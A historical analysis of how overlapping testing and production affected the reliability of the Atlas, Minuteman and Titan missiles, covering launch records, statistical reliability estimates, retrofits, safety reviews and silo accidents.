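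The model does not cover what happens when necessary modifications go unfunded. Perry points out that if they cost more than a service can afford, the weapon may never reach its expected capability. Overlap then lowers reliability, while the program's accounts may show no sign of trouble. Perry and colleagues put the cost of Atlas at between 0.70 and 1.32 times its estimates, depending on which estimate they used. Those ratios suggest that spending did not greatly exceed the estimates, but they don't measure how many faults remained in the missiles.

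*G* may also be smaller than it looks. Perry found that with heavy overlap, an effective capability could come as much as two or three years after the official operational date. If a program declares its first units ready three years early and then spends two years repairing them, it has gained one year of effective service. Perry and colleagues also argued that finishing development before production would not appreciably delay a true operational capability.

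Their evidence came largely from aircraft, so it may not apply as well to missiles. A new fighter can usually fly from an existing base, but Atlas needed new launch sites, and starting those early could save time even if starting the missiles early saved little. The Air Force could in principle have started the sites first and delayed missile production, at the risk of having to rebuild some sites.

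### What was a month worth?

Critics of concurrency argued that early production either freezes a premature design or fills warehouses with superseded parts. They considered substantial concurrency acceptable "only in the face of dire emergency". Elmer Staats, the head of Congress's audit office, set out their position in testimony reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Staats testimony on prototyping and parallel undocumented development* (2018).

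In the late 1950s the emergency was the "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in ICBMs that many American officials expected but that did not appear. In early 1960 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, it estimated that there were only 10 to 25 launchers and that the number would not rise much in the following months. The United States already had 27 operational Atlas missiles in May 1961, and a far larger bomber force. Atlas production was due to peak late in 1961, so a hidden fault would have spread fastest just when the main reason for hurrying had gone.

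The usual reply is that the planners could not have known this, and I think that is a good reply for the decisions of 1955 to 1958. Klein, a critic of early production, wrote that what looks clear in retrospect has little relevance to how people should decide beforehand. Glennan, in *Policies for Military Research and Development*, another RAND paper, adds that a weapon's usefulness depends partly on decisions the enemy has not yet made, which intelligence cannot reveal.

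Overlapping testing and production was a kind of insurance against a Soviet lead. Suppose fielding missiles a month sooner was worth $56 million if the Soviet Union was ahead and nothing otherwise. In the starting case above, overlap breaks even when each month gained is worth $14 million, so it was worthwhile if planners saw at least a 25% chance of a Soviet lead, which was a reasonable belief after Sputnik.

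The American position in ICBMs in 1961 was also partly a result of starting early. If the Air Force had waited for successful flights before starting its bases, it might have had few or no ICBMs that September, and the Soviet Union might have had a small lead. That lead might not have mattered, given the American bombers.

But planners made the decision more than once. Klein's advice to commit in stages, as information arrives, applies to information about the threat as well as the technology. By 1961 the Air Force knew more about both, but contracts and half-built silos made it expensive to act on that knowledge.

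Defenders of the early missiles can also argue that an unreliable missile may still deter. In May 1961, 22 Atlas missiles were ready to fire. The generals expected about half to work, but neither they nor a Soviet leader would have known the true figure. If it was only 20% and the missiles failed independently, the chance that all 22 would fail was 0.8²², or less than 1%, and a Soviet leader planning an attack would have had to expect about four hydrogen bombs in return.

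The argument has two weak points. If there was a 10% chance that every missile shared a disabling fault, the chance of total failure was at least 10%, however many missiles stood on alert. The missiles also had to survive a first strike, and those at the exposed early Atlas sites might not have.

Deterrence of this kind also needs only a few working missiles, so the first two dozen provide most of the benefit, and there is much less reason to build 14 a month while testing continues. The Strategic Air Command also wanted to be able to destroy a list of targets, and for that purpose a missile that worked half the time was worth roughly half as much as a reliable one.

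## Launch records: the first Atlas missiles in military hands

In May 1961, the generals told Congress that only about half the Atlas missiles on alert would work. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) had already tried launching some itself. Between September 1959 and October 1960, its squadron at Vandenberg fired eight Atlas D missiles. The first three launches succeeded and the next five failed.

An Atlas lifted off on two booster engines and a central engine called the sustainer, then dropped the boosters after about two minutes. Its autopilot sensed turns with gyros, small spinning wheels that resist being tilted.

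Ward and Montgomery (1996) describe each failed Atlas flight in *Modeling Unlikely Space-Booster Failures in Risk Calculations*, a safety study for the Air Force. All Things Atlas Historical Center's *Atlas Missile 6D*, *Atlas Missile 74D*, *Atlas Missile 47D* and *Atlas Missile 33D* add details about the crews and launch pads.

| Date | Missile | Outcome | Recorded cause of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
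| 9 September 1959 | 12D | Success, within a mile of its target | |
| 26 January 1960 | 6D | Success | Guidance briefly steered it onto a wrong heading |
| 22 April 1960 | 25D | Success | |
| 6 May 1960 | 23D | Lost control; destroyed after 26 seconds | Pitch gyro not working |
| 22 July 1960 | 74D | Broke up after 69 seconds | Gyro motor fault; missile tipped over too fast |
| 12 September 1960 | 47D | Fell about 535 miles short | Pressure control failed; sustainer lost thrust |
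| 29 September 1960 | 33D | Missed by 1,200 miles | Electrical plug pulled out; boosters cut off early and stayed attached |
| 12 October 1960 | 81D | Broke up after 72 seconds | Heat damaged a pressure-sensing line; oxygen tank burst |

### Five failures, but not the first five

The San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness, Brief Deployment Then Stand-Down* gives a different account, in which Convair trained the SAC crews, everyone presumed them ready to take over in September 1960, and their first five launches were "dismal failures". Yet the same page describes the September 1959 launch by SAC's squadron as a complete success.

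Five launches in a row did fail, starting with the fourth. The Press' wire report on the loss of 81D, *Atlas Missile Explodes* (1960), called it the eighth training launch from the base, which agrees with the table. The museum's date is also doubtful, since two of the five failures came before September. The museum may be counting only launches that SAC directed without Convair's supervision, but the All Things Atlas Historical Center credits the successful January launch to an all-Air Force crew. More likely, someone retelling the story changed "five in a row" to "the first five".

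The streak alone doesn't show that Atlas was worse than the generals thought. If each missile had a 50% chance of working, eight launches would include five straight failures about 8% of the time, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

### Why Florida did better than California

Development teams at Cape Canaveral had much better results with the same model. In 1960 they launched 18 D missiles in ballistic tests, not counting those that carried satellites or spacecraft. Fifteen succeeded, one fell 40 miles short, and two exploded at the pad. Vandenberg had three successes in eight that year, including one in December. If missiles at both places had been equally reliable, a gap at least this large in the Cape's favor would have occurred by chance only about 3% of the time.

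The contrast was sharpest in September, when 47D fell short in the Pacific and, a week later, the Cape team launched 79D on a 9,030-mile flight that ended on target off South Africa.

The two sets of launches measured different things. Engineers often changed something on development flights to see what would happen, and some of the Cape's failures were failures of those experiments. Both Cape explosions, in March and April 1960, came while engineers were trying a new way of starting the engines. They never established exactly why the fuel burned unevenly, but they went back to the old method for a while.

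Development teams could also repair a missile and try again. On 2 August 1960 a sensor shut down the engines of missile 32D during a launch attempt. Engineers found tiny leaks in the sustainer, replaced it, and launched the missile successfully a week later. The flight record shows one success. By the SAC standard that Anderson described in 1960, the 2 August attempt would have been a failure, because the missile did not launch when ordered to. SAC also wanted missiles to launch within their designed reaction time, with automatic equipment doing what engineers did by hand in Florida.

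The Vandenberg launches came closer to testing the whole weapon, including the launcher, the manuals and the crew. But they were also training flights, so a poor result could reflect an unreliable missile or an inexperienced crew.

Missiles 12D and 6D were launched from gantry pads much like those in Florida, and both launches succeeded. The other six missiles used horizontal launchers like those at the operational bases, which raised the missile upright before firing, and only one of these launches succeeded. The recorded causes of failure lie mostly in the missiles, but six launches are too few to settle whether the new launchers contributed. Age is a weaker explanation. The Air Force had held 33D for a year before it failed, but 74D failed within six weeks of delivery.

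Even these launches were easier than wartime launches would have been. Anderson wanted some tests to come without notice, to put realistic pressure on crews and equipment, and complained that SAC was not allowed to fire from its operational bases.

### The inquiry and Golden Ram

General Curtis LeMay, who became Air Force chief of staff in 1961, set up a board to investigate. *Support Reliability Metrics for Launch Systems* (Reagan and Monahan, 1994) reports that the board blamed inadequate testing, poor facilities, insufficient training and technical data, and poor configuration and quality control. According to the museum, investigators also found that Atlas was far from ready for the Air Force to operate without supervision.

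Configuration control means tracking which parts and changes each missile contains, so that its manuals, spares and test equipment match. Fielding missiles during development makes this harder because engineers keep changing the design, and manuals and other technical data may describe an earlier version. Poor quality control and bad training could occur on any schedule, although haste probably makes both worse.

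The Air Force responded with Golden Ram, a program the museum dates from November 1960 to August 1961. It gave crews intensive training and simplified the manuals and procedures. Reagan and Monahan write that it put all of the board's findings into effect, which would also have meant better testing, facilities and control over parts. The clearest hardware change of the period was a device that detected whether a gyro's wheel was spinning. The Air Force began introducing it in 1961, but the device was older than Golden Ram and did not reach every missile.

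General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, argued in 1960 that better reliability depended on an effective test program. Air Force headquarters agreed but warned that the missiles were being "over exercised", so testing itself might be wearing them out.

SAC ended its run of failures on 16 December 1960, when missile 99D flew 4,384 miles to Eniwetok, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *On This Day in History* (2024). Reagan and Monahan report that 3 of 16 Atlas missiles succeeded before the inquiry's recommendations took effect and 23 of 25 afterwards. The table also shows three successes, but it lists only eight attempts. The other eight may have been countdowns that ended without a launch, or accidents such as the explosion of 19D on its pad in March 1960. That explosion happened during a propellant loading exercise, in which crews fueled a missile and rehearsed the countdown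 without launching.

Using 3 of 8 as the earlier record still leaves a large improvement. The 95% intervals barely overlap, at roughly 9% to 76% before and 74% to 99% after. Golden Ram probably contributed to the improvement, but some recovery was likely anyway because the Air Force began the program after an unusually bad run and engineers were improving the missile at the same time.

The improvement did not extend to the newer models. Of the first seven E and F missiles launched from Vandenberg, between June 1961 and December 1962, only one succeeded completely. Most of these launches were from the test sites built for each model. By the end of that period, the E and F equipped most of the Atlas squadrons.

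It did not last for the D either. From January to mid-October 1963, seven of the 14 D missiles launched from Vandenberg failed. One was 46D, which had been assigned to the operational base at Warren, according to All Things Atlas Historical Center's *Atlas Missile 46D*. The Air Force had received it three years earlier, so it was more representative of the missiles on alert than a new one would have been.

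### Schriever's five in a row

Schriever would not accept Golden Ram as finished until the program produced five successful launches in a row, the last two by SAC crews with no help from Convair. The museum says the program met this condition by August 1961, which is hard to reconcile with the launch dates. Only three D missiles flew ballistic tests from Vandenberg between November 1960 and August 1961. All three succeeded, but the fifth straight success did not come until 7 December 1961. The museum may have the end date wrong, or officials may have counted satellite launches too.

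Whichever launches they counted, five successes are weak proof of reliability. If each missile works with probability *r*, and launches are independent, the chance of five successes in five tries is *r*⁵. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*r* = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

A missile with a true reliability of 55% would therefore pass about one time in 20. The 55% is a one-sided limit, which gives only the lowest plausible reliability. The two-sided method used earlier for intervals gives a lower limit of 48%.

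A program could also keep launching until it had five successes in a row, since a failure only restarted the count. The last column below gives the average number of launches this would take.

| True reliability | Chance of passing with the first five | Average launches until five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 62 |
| 60% | 8% | 30 |
| 80% | 33% | 10 |
| 90% | 59% | 7 |

Allowing ten launches instead of five raises the chance that a missile that works 60% of the time will achieve five straight successes from 8% to 23%. Good missiles can also miss this standard at first, since one that works 90% of the time has about a 41% chance of at least one failure in its first five launches.

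The condition about SAC crews was even weaker. The inquiry had doubted that they could operate Atlas on their own, yet only two of the five launches had to test this. At the same confidence level, two successes in two tries are consistent with a reliability as low as 22%.

The Air Force would have needed 29 straight successes to show 90% reliability with 95% confidence, which would have taken about four years at the rate of the first eight launches. Schriever's rule of five in a row was a practical compromise. Investigators can also learn more from a launch than whether it succeeded, such as whether the crew followed the manual and whether a part came close to breaking. Five straight successes were a reasonable check that the program had fixed its most obvious problems, but they could not show that Atlas had reached the 90% target.

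### Which faults would more testing have caught?

The board criticized training, but none of the five failures has been firmly traced to a crew mistake. The crews or their manuals could still be to blame, because flight records usually show which part failed but not whether someone had installed or adjusted it wrongly.

The loss of 81D looks like the result of a design fault. As the missile rose from the launcher, a heat shield came off and engine heat damaged a connection in the line that sensed tank pressure. The system then wrongly detected a drop in pressure and pumped in helium until the oxygen tank burst. Similar connections in the hydraulic system had overheated on an E missile at the Cape a day earlier, and they overheated on another in November. In March 1963, 46D lost a heat shield at liftoff and then its hydraulic fluid.

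More flights before deployment would probably have exposed this weakness, but perhaps not quickly. A fault that destroys one missile in 20 has a 36% chance of causing no failures in 20 launches.

The failures of 47D and 33D are harder to classify. Ward and Montgomery attribute 47D's failure to an oxygen regulator, while the All Things Atlas Historical Center blames a loss of helium control pressure. A bad part, a poor design or careless preparation could have caused it. The plug that came out of 33D might have been badly designed or badly fastened.

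Operational testing is best suited to finding mistakes in procedure, because engineers who know a missile well can often work around a bad manual. In October 1963, for example, a crew loaded missile 163D with helium that was too warm. The tanks lost pressure in flight and the missile broke up.

The Air Force could have looked for such problems with a small batch of missiles before activating more squadrons. A strictly sequential program would not have worked, because a realistic test required some production missiles and finished launchers. But eight launches were enough to show that something was badly wrong, and the Air Force began activating squadrons beyond Vandenberg in September 1960, in the middle of the run of failures. Waiting until the end of Golden Ram would have delayed those activations by about 11 months.

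The gyro failures are the best evidence against the hurried schedule, because the problem had already appeared in development flights. In July 1958 a failed gyro sent an early Atlas out of control over Florida. Engineers thought of the spin detector that same year, but the Air Force did not start introducing it until 1961.

In between, SAC lost 23D and 74D. On 23D, a wire touching the gyro's casing had apparently short-circuited the motor, which suggests a manufacturing defect. On 74D, investigators suspected either a wrong motor speed or a faulty steering signal. A gyro's response to a steering command is inversely proportional to its wheel speed, so a wheel turning at 59% of the proper speed would have pitched the missile 69% too fast, which is the excess Ward and Montgomery report.

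To fix this fault, the Air Force needed to hold missiles back until it had fitted the repair, or to retrofit those it had already accepted. It did not need more test flights to find the fault. In March 1963 another D missile, 102D, tumbled out of control and destroyed itself after 33 seconds. Its pitch gyro, an old type without the detector, had been turning too slowly or not at all. The Air Force then checked the other Atlas missiles at Vandenberg and found two more with the same old gyros.

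## Operational tests: Minuteman I reliability and its retrofits

Minuteman was simpler to operate than Atlas. It burned solid fuel, so crews had no propellant to load, and it sat in an unmanned silo connected by buried cables to a distant control center. The Air Force also tested it more systematically, by firing a planned sample of missiles from the bases. Most of those tests came after the missiles had gone on alert.

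### On alert before the first success

Most of the dates here come from *Cape Canaveral Minuteman Chronology 1959-1970* (2016) and *Vandenberg AFB Minuteman Chronology 1960-1988* (2016), which accompany David Stumpf's history of the missile.

The first Minuteman I test missile flew 4,600 miles from Florida on 1 February 1961, with all its stages working. The second veered off course. Engineers had already fired mock-up missiles from silos, stopping after eight of 18 planned tests because all eight had worked. The first complete missile they tried to launch from a silo, in August 1961, exploded just after ignition. By the end of June 1962, 13 of 16 flights had succeeded.

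On 28 September 1962 a SAC crew at Vandenberg launched the first Minuteman in full operational configuration, with the ground equipment the bases would use. The missile malfunctioned, and the range safety officer destroyed it. Less than four weeks later, during the Cuban missile crisis, SAC put its first ten Minuteman missiles on alert at Malmstrom, Montana. No launch in full operational configuration succeeded at Vandenberg until 11 April 1963.

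Minuteman I came in two models, A and B. Minuteman II, its successor, followed much the same pattern.

| | Minuteman I, model A | Minuteman I, model B | Minuteman II |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test flight | February 1961 | December 1962 | September 1964 |
| First missiles on alert | October 1962 | Second half of 1963 | October 1965 |
| End of operational tests | November 1964 | July 1965 | October 1970 (first phase) |
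| Missiles deployed by then | 150 | 650 | About 500 |

The Pentagon approved production of the first 150 missiles in March 1960, almost a year before the first flight, so Minuteman scores 100 on Glass's concurrency scale.

Early in 1963 TIME counted 18 successes, four partial successes and six failures in Minuteman tests. Three of the last five tests had failed at least partially. Full successes made up 64% of the total, compared with a success rate of 81% the previous June. If both counts used the same standard, only five of the 12 flights after June 1962 succeeded completely. If the June count included partial successes, as many as nine may have. Twelve flights are too few to show that the missile was getting worse, but the results gave little reason for confidence while the Air Force was filling silos in Montana.

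### What the war planners assumed

A briefing the President received at Offutt on 29 September 1964 led the deputy secretary of defense to ask how reliable Minuteman was. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied two days later with a top-secret memorandum, *MINUTEMAN Missile Reliability* (1964).

Planners chose a reliability figure for the national nuclear war plan before they had enough test results. They assigned a newly deployed type of missile a reliability of 0.2, then raised it to 0.4 when the type was ready to start its operational tests. Within 90 days of the end of those tests, they raised it to 0.6 if the results supported the change.

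Reliability strongly affected how many missiles each target needed. If missiles fail independently, a 95% chance that at least one works requires 14 missiles at a reliability of 0.2, six at 0.4 and four at 0.6. Low reliability also reduced the benefit of deploying early, since at 0.2 a full wing of 150 missiles could be expected to provide only 30 working ones.

The 0.2 was a cautious rule, not a finding that four in five new missiles would fail. Wheeler's memorandum states that the system had proved accurate, but its two examples give weak support. Model A's planning figure of 0.6 closely matched its test result of 0.61, but Model B's planning figure was 0.4 and its result was 0.65. Neither example tests the 0.2, because that figure applied before operational tests had started.

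### The results, split into launch and flight

The memorandum gives the number of attempts, launches and successful flights for each model. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Attempts | Launches | Successful flights | Launch reliability | Flight reliability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 26 | 22 | 16 | 0.85 (0.66–0.94) | 0.73 (0.52–0.87) | 0.61 (0.43–0.78) |
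| Model B | 23 | 21 | 15 | 0.91 (0.73–0.98) | 0.71 (0.50–0.86) | 0.65 (0.45–0.81) |

(The overall figure for model A is really 0.615, which the memorandum rounds down. The intervals use Wilson's method, a common approximation. The exact method used earlier for Atlas gives slightly wider overall ranges, 0.41–0.80 and 0.43–0.84.)

Both models lost more missiles in flight than at launch. Their overall ranges both include 50%, the estimate General Bradley gave Congress for Atlas in 1961. Minuteman was probably the better missile, but these tests alone could not prove that it beat that estimate.

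The test results also do not support Colonel Phillips's forecast that Minuteman would reach full reliability from about the second wing, which was the first to receive model B. Model B did slightly better than model A overall and slightly worse in flight, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The Air Force planned 25 launches for A and 50 for B, but even 50 attempts with the same success rate would still leave a range of about 0.51 to 0.77 for the true rate.

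The *Vandenberg AFB Minuteman IB Launch Record* (2016), which Stumpf adapted from an online launch database, shows a much higher success rate for the B model. It lists 21 operational test launches up to 29 September 1964, the same number as the memorandum, but marks only one as a failure, while the memorandum implies six. Over the whole program of 50 launches, it marks four failures, a success rate of 92%.

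The most likely explanation is that the list and the memorandum used different standards for success. A missile can fly normally and still drop its reentry vehicle far from the target, or the vehicle's arming equipment can fail. A launch database might count such a flight as a success, but a war planner would not. If so, the list shows that Minuteman seldom blew up or lost control, and the memorandum is the better guide to whether it would have destroyed its targets. However, the memorandum describes its data as raw, and later analysis may have reclassified some of the failures.

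### Warheads removed and missiles moved

The tests had "some lack of operational realism," according to the memorandum, partly because crews had to remove the nuclear warhead. The reliability figures of 0.61 and 0.65 therefore cover only launch and flight. If the warhead worked 95% of the time, the figure for A would fall from 0.61 to about 0.58.

Crews also had to remove each missile from its silo and take it to Vandenberg. It was tested there in a different silo, with different cables and batteries, so the test could not reveal faults in the equipment at its original silo. Technicians handling the missile might find and fix a defect that would have stayed hidden in Montana, which would make the force look more reliable than it was. The journey could also damage the missile and make the force look less reliable.

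SAC tried to make the tests less artificial. For a double launch in February 1966, the Malmstrom wing took two missiles from its own silos, installed and maintained them at Vandenberg, and fired them. One was more than three years old, although a depot had reworked one of the two beforehand.

The most direct test was to fire a missile from an operational base, which SAC had wanted to do since 1960. On 1 March 1965 the Air Force successfully launched a model B from Ellsworth, South Dakota. The Air Force did much worse with Minuteman II. TIME reported that crews at Grand Forks, North Dakota, tried three times in October 1966, and each time a red light showed that the missile was unable or unsafe to fire. The causes were a failed nozzle-control unit, a fault in a fail-safe arming circuit, and a guidance failure that investigators traced to a tiny capacitor. *Minuteman II Missile*, a web page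 about the missile's history, lists only two of the 1966 attempts but reports another failed attempt in August 1968.

If a missile has an 80% chance of launching, three failures in a row should happen less than 1% of the time. That calculation somewhat overstates the case against Minuteman II, because repeated attempts at one site are not independent samples of the force. Still, its development flights had all succeeded from September 1964 until at least July 1966, and they gave no reason to expect the failures at Grand Forks.

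### Electronics that had to run for years

The guidance system was the hardest part of Minuteman to make reliable. Gyros take hours to warm up, so a missile that had to launch at the first sign of attack needed much of its electronics running all the time, perhaps for years. Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* reported that Autonetics, the guidance contractor, responded by trying to make parts about 100 times as reliable as existing ones.

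According to *Missile Guidance System*, the computer in Minuteman I contained 6,282 diodes, 1,521 transistors, 1,116 capacitors and 504 resistors, or 9,423 parts in all. The finished guidance system averaged about 5,000 hours between failures. If any failed part stopped the computer, the average part had to run for at least 5,000 × 9,423 hours, or about 47 million hours, between failures.

Even then, each missile would need a guidance repair nearly twice a year (8,760 hours), and a force of 800 would need about 1,400 repairs a year.

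The parts program was preventive, so it should not count as a retrofit. It also shows that managers of a concurrent program can put great effort into reliability before deployment when they know which part is likely to fail.

### The Fletcher committee and the launch controls

Some of the most important changes to Minuteman concerned launch control and targeting rather than broken parts. The original design let crews launch the missiles only in groups of 50. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pressed the Air Force for more choice about which missiles to launch and at what targets, and for better protection against an accidental or unauthorized launch. The Air Force asked a committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive, to study both issues.

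The Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) compares the launch system to a big computer running 50 missiles. About 1,000 wires left each control center, carrying codes for everything from routine checks to launch. The designers had calculated that an accidental launch was extraordinarily unlikely. The study group replied that the designers were much more likely to have overlooked the worst way the system could fail, so such small probabilities meant very little.

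It recommended a separate "launch enable" system that would keep every missile disabled until an order arrived over a different network. It also recommended constant monitoring of the decoder wheel, which mechanically locked the launch signal, and advised against putting missiles on alert without that monitoring. An extra lock can fail to open on command, but if it works 99% of the time, overall reliability falls only from 0.61 to about 0.60.

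The production schedule limited the committee's choices. The most flexible proposal for selecting missiles and targets would have changed almost every subsystem, and the Air Force could not have introduced it before the fifth wing. Another could have been ready by the third wing but was hard to retrofit. The committee chose a system whose main features could go into the first wing, with the rest following in the second and the retrofit finished by the third. This system was also the safest against accidental launch, though it was less flexible than the first proposal.

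A major change could take two years to go from proposal to operational squadron. The Air Force planned to activate the first wing in July 1963 and another every three months after that. A major change proposed when the committee reported in September 1961 might therefore have come too late for the first wing, and each further three months of delay would have added another wing to retrofit.

Here the committee blamed concurrency directly. It thought all the safety features it proposed could have been suggested two or three years earlier if civilian officials and the President's science advisers had attended the early design reviews. Pentagon rules called for most safety studies in the last 90 days before a weapon entered service. That left time to change procedures, but changing equipment already in production took about three years.

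To solve this problem, the Air Force needed more people to question the requirements before it built the equipment, not more flight tests. Schriever's short chain of approvals had made such questioning less likely.

### Repairs and improvements

Small repairs continued after the missiles went on alert. Boeing, which assembled and tested Minuteman, described several in its *WS-133A Maintainability Progress Report* for February 1963. One involved a $790 test set for the units that steered the missile's nozzles. The test set's connector wore out in normal use, and the depot could not replace it, so six sets went back to Boeing. The first took 75 days to return. A change board then approved a plug that eliminated the troublesome cable.

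A second, less urgent problem was that technicians at Malmstrom had difficulty fitting shock mounts to the batteries in the silos. Boeing roughly estimated that a simpler mount would cost $271,200 to introduce and save $926,420, for a net gain of about $655,000. The savings applied only from the third wing onward. Boeing closed the request after discovering that the same change had already been proposed and cancelled.

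Neither problem would have stopped a missile from flying, but a bad connector on a test set can damage the good part being tested.

Minuteman I's other changes varied in how much they owed to overlap:

| Change | Kind of change | Role of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a first-stage flaw that cost model A 2,000 miles of range | Repair, made in model B | Large: the Air Force knew of the flaw and deployed 150 missiles anyway |
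| Launch enable system | New safety requirement | Large: the review came after the design was fixed |
| Refurbishing third-stage thrust-termination ports, which grew less reliable | Repair of an apparent aging fault | Probably small: a longer test program might have ended before the fault appeared |
| More targets, longer range and new guidance in Minuteman II | Planned improvement | None as a cause |

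McNamara approved the eventual replacement of all 800 Minuteman I missiles with Minuteman II on 8 November 1963, a year before the operational tests of model A ended, so those tests cannot have been the reason. Minuteman II had a larger second stage, a range of 7,000 miles instead of 6,300, and enough memory for eight targets. Its new guidance platform also eliminated a slow alignment procedure, according to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024). Counting this replacement as a retrofit would greatly exaggerate the cost of early deployment.

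Contractors had to refit every silo and control center, which was expensive. They worked at Whiteman, Missouri, from May 1966 to October 1967, then at Malmstrom until July 1969. The model A missiles had served for about four to six years, compared with just over two for the last Atlas squadrons.

### Minuteman II repeats the pattern

The new guidance system used microcircuits, a recent invention. It ran for only hundreds of hours between failures, according to *Minuteman II Missile*, and Autonetics struggled to build enough sets to equip new missiles and replace failed sets.

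Suppose the average time between guidance failures was 500 hours. Each missile would then need about 17 guidance repairs a year, and the 200 Minuteman II missiles in service by April 1967 would need about 3,500, more than twice as many as 800 of the older missiles would need. If each replacement took two days, a missile would be ready 91% of the time. If a shortage of spares stretched replacement to two weeks, it would be ready only 60% of the time. A score based on launches and flights does not include these losses, because a missile with failed guidance is off alert and nobody tries to fire it.

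The development flights had not revealed the problem because they were too short. A set that fails once in 500 hours has about one chance in 10,000 of failing in any given three minutes. The real risk was higher because flight is rougher than sitting in a silo, but 20 or so good flights were still little evidence that a set could run for months before launch.

A ground test could have revealed the problem quickly. Thirty sets running for six weeks would have accumulated about 30,000 hours. At 500 hours between failures, engineers would have expected about 60 failures, compared with six at the older system's rate. The main difficulty is that the sets would have had to come from the real production line, since the trouble may have come from making microcircuits in quantity. The test would therefore have required a short production run and a pause, which is much less than finishing all development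 before building anything.

The Air Force put its first ten Minuteman II missiles on alert on 31 October 1965, five weeks before the first one in operational configuration flew from Vandenberg. In May 1967 it suspended the shakedown launches for 18 months because of recurrent guidance failures and a "serious accuracy bias". During the suspension, contractors finished converting Whiteman and the first squadron at Malmstrom. Formal operational tests began only in April 1969, and the first launch failed.

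Autonetics eventually fixed the guidance system, which later earned a good reputation. But the usual defense of early deployment is weak here, because the missile gap had long since disappeared and the United States already had 800 Minuteman I missiles in place. At Whiteman and Malmstrom, the Air Force was replacing missiles that had dependable guidance with missiles whose guidance was unreliable.

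### How much the overlap explains

Minuteman's designers had learned from Atlas. They removed the fueling procedure, made the launch sites far more uniform, and worked on the electronics before deployment. SAC also had a proper sampling plan for Minuteman, whereas the first Atlas squadron had eight launches that doubled as training. These changes did not reduce the overlap between testing and deployment, which was at least as great as it had been for Atlas.

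The Minuteman I test scores cannot show how much of the unreliability came from haste, because the memorandum gives no cause for any of the failures. A slower program might have raised reliability from 0.61 to 0.8, or it might have produced the same missile two years later. Particular decisions are stronger evidence of the effects of haste, such as deploying 150 missiles with a known loss of range and leaving the safety review until the design was hard to change.

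The two guidance systems offer a better comparison. The same contractor built both for the same service, and both went on alert before operational testing. One ran for about 5,000 hours between failures, while the other, which used new microcircuits, ran for hundreds. Testing and deployment overlapped heavily in both programs, so the overlap cannot account for a difference that large. The microcircuits are a much better explanation. But the schedule put the immature system into hundreds of silos, where every failure took a missile off alert until a spare arrived.

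## Accident investigations: explosions and fires in Atlas and Titan silos

The Minuteman tests produced a failure rate but did not identify the causes. Accident investigators looked for the causes of a few explosions and fires in Atlas and Titan silos.

The Atlas F, the Atlas model kept in silos, and the Titan I both burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. Liquid oxygen boils at −297°F, so a missile could not stand on alert with it aboard. Crews kept it in insulated tanks inside the silo and pumped it into the missile only after an order to launch, as Simpson (2006) explains in *LOX and RP-1*, an article in a missile veterans' newsletter. Oxygen doesn't burn by itself, but it makes oil, dust and wiring burn fiercely, and a mixture of liquid oxygen and kerosene can explode from a slight knock. Leaking oxygen collected inside a silo, whereas crews had loaded the earlier Atlas models in the open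 air.

Loading took up to ten minutes. An elevator then lifted the missile and its platform, which together weighed more than 550,000 pounds, over 100 feet to the surface. The crew could not add oxygen there, so it soon had to either launch the missile or lower it, still full, and drain it.

Haste played some part in the choice of propellant. When engineers designed these missiles, solid-fuel motors were too primitive to carry a heavy warhead. In August 1957 scientists began urging research on liquid propellants that could stay in a missile's tanks, according to a December 1960 review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Titan II later used such propellants and could launch in about a minute, compared with 15 minutes for Titan I, according to the National Park Service. But by August 1957 Atlas had already flown, and waiting for a better propellant would have meant giving up the head start the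 program was meant to gain. The Air Force later built 126 silos for missiles that used liquid oxygen, 72 for Atlas F and 54 for Titan I.

### The first explosions: Titan I

The Air Force had a single silo at Vandenberg for testing Titan I's elevator and ground equipment. On 3 December 1960, a crew raised a fully loaded missile and began to lower it. The elevator's brake failed, and the missile fell to the bottom and exploded. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force never repaired the silo, according to the Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)*.

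Test silos are built to expose failures like this one, which came well before any Titan I went on alert. But by the time the Air Force accepted the test silo in June 1960, contractors had been working since January on nine operational silos near Beale, California. The overlap did not cause the brake failure, but it made any fix more expensive, because changes to the elevator would have had to go into silos already under construction. No Titan I launched successfully from an elevator until September 1961, about seven weeks after builders had finished the first operational sites in Colorado.

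The next explosions were on 24 May 1962 at the Beale site near Chico. Contractors were checking out a silo when two blasts destroyed a Titan I and badly damaged the silo. The Air Force blamed a blocked vent and a blocked valve, according to the California State Military Museum's *Beale Air Force Base Titan Complex 1C/4C*. Two weeks later a flash fire in another silo killed a worker. Repairs to the first silo started with a $1.25 million contract, and the site became operational in March 1963, six months after the squadron went on alert.

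Some 400 changes to the plans had raised the price of the Beale silos from about $30.2 million to more than $40 million. That many changes give workers many chances to leave something in the wrong place. But Chico is weak evidence against the schedule, because the finding doesn't explain what blocked the vent, and a slower program would also have had to check out every silo with real propellants.

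### What a propellant loading exercise involved

Once the Air Force owned the silos, crews had to show that the silos worked. The crews could not launch missiles from operational bases, so they rehearsed every step short of launch.

To prepare an Atlas F for a simulated launch, technicians removed the warhead, the battery and anything explosive, such as the engine igniters. They locked the missile to its platform and set up four television cameras. When the countdown began, the crew pumped 18,600 gallons of liquid oxygen into the missile, which already held 12,000 gallons of kerosene. The elevator raised the missile, and the equipment simulated a launch and flight. The crew then lowered the missile and spent about 45 minutes draining the oxygen. Restoring the silo to alert took as long as preparing it.

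Nuclear safety rules barred having kerosene, oxygen and a warhead on the missile together. To comply, Titan I crews normally removed the kerosene and left the warhead in place, while Atlas crews removed the warhead because the thin-skinned missile had to stay filled or pressurized. Atlas exercises therefore put fuel and oxygen together in the silo, which Titan I exercises normally avoided. Simpson lists several Titan I accidents but considers none as serious as those with Atlas F, and this difference in procedure may be one reason.

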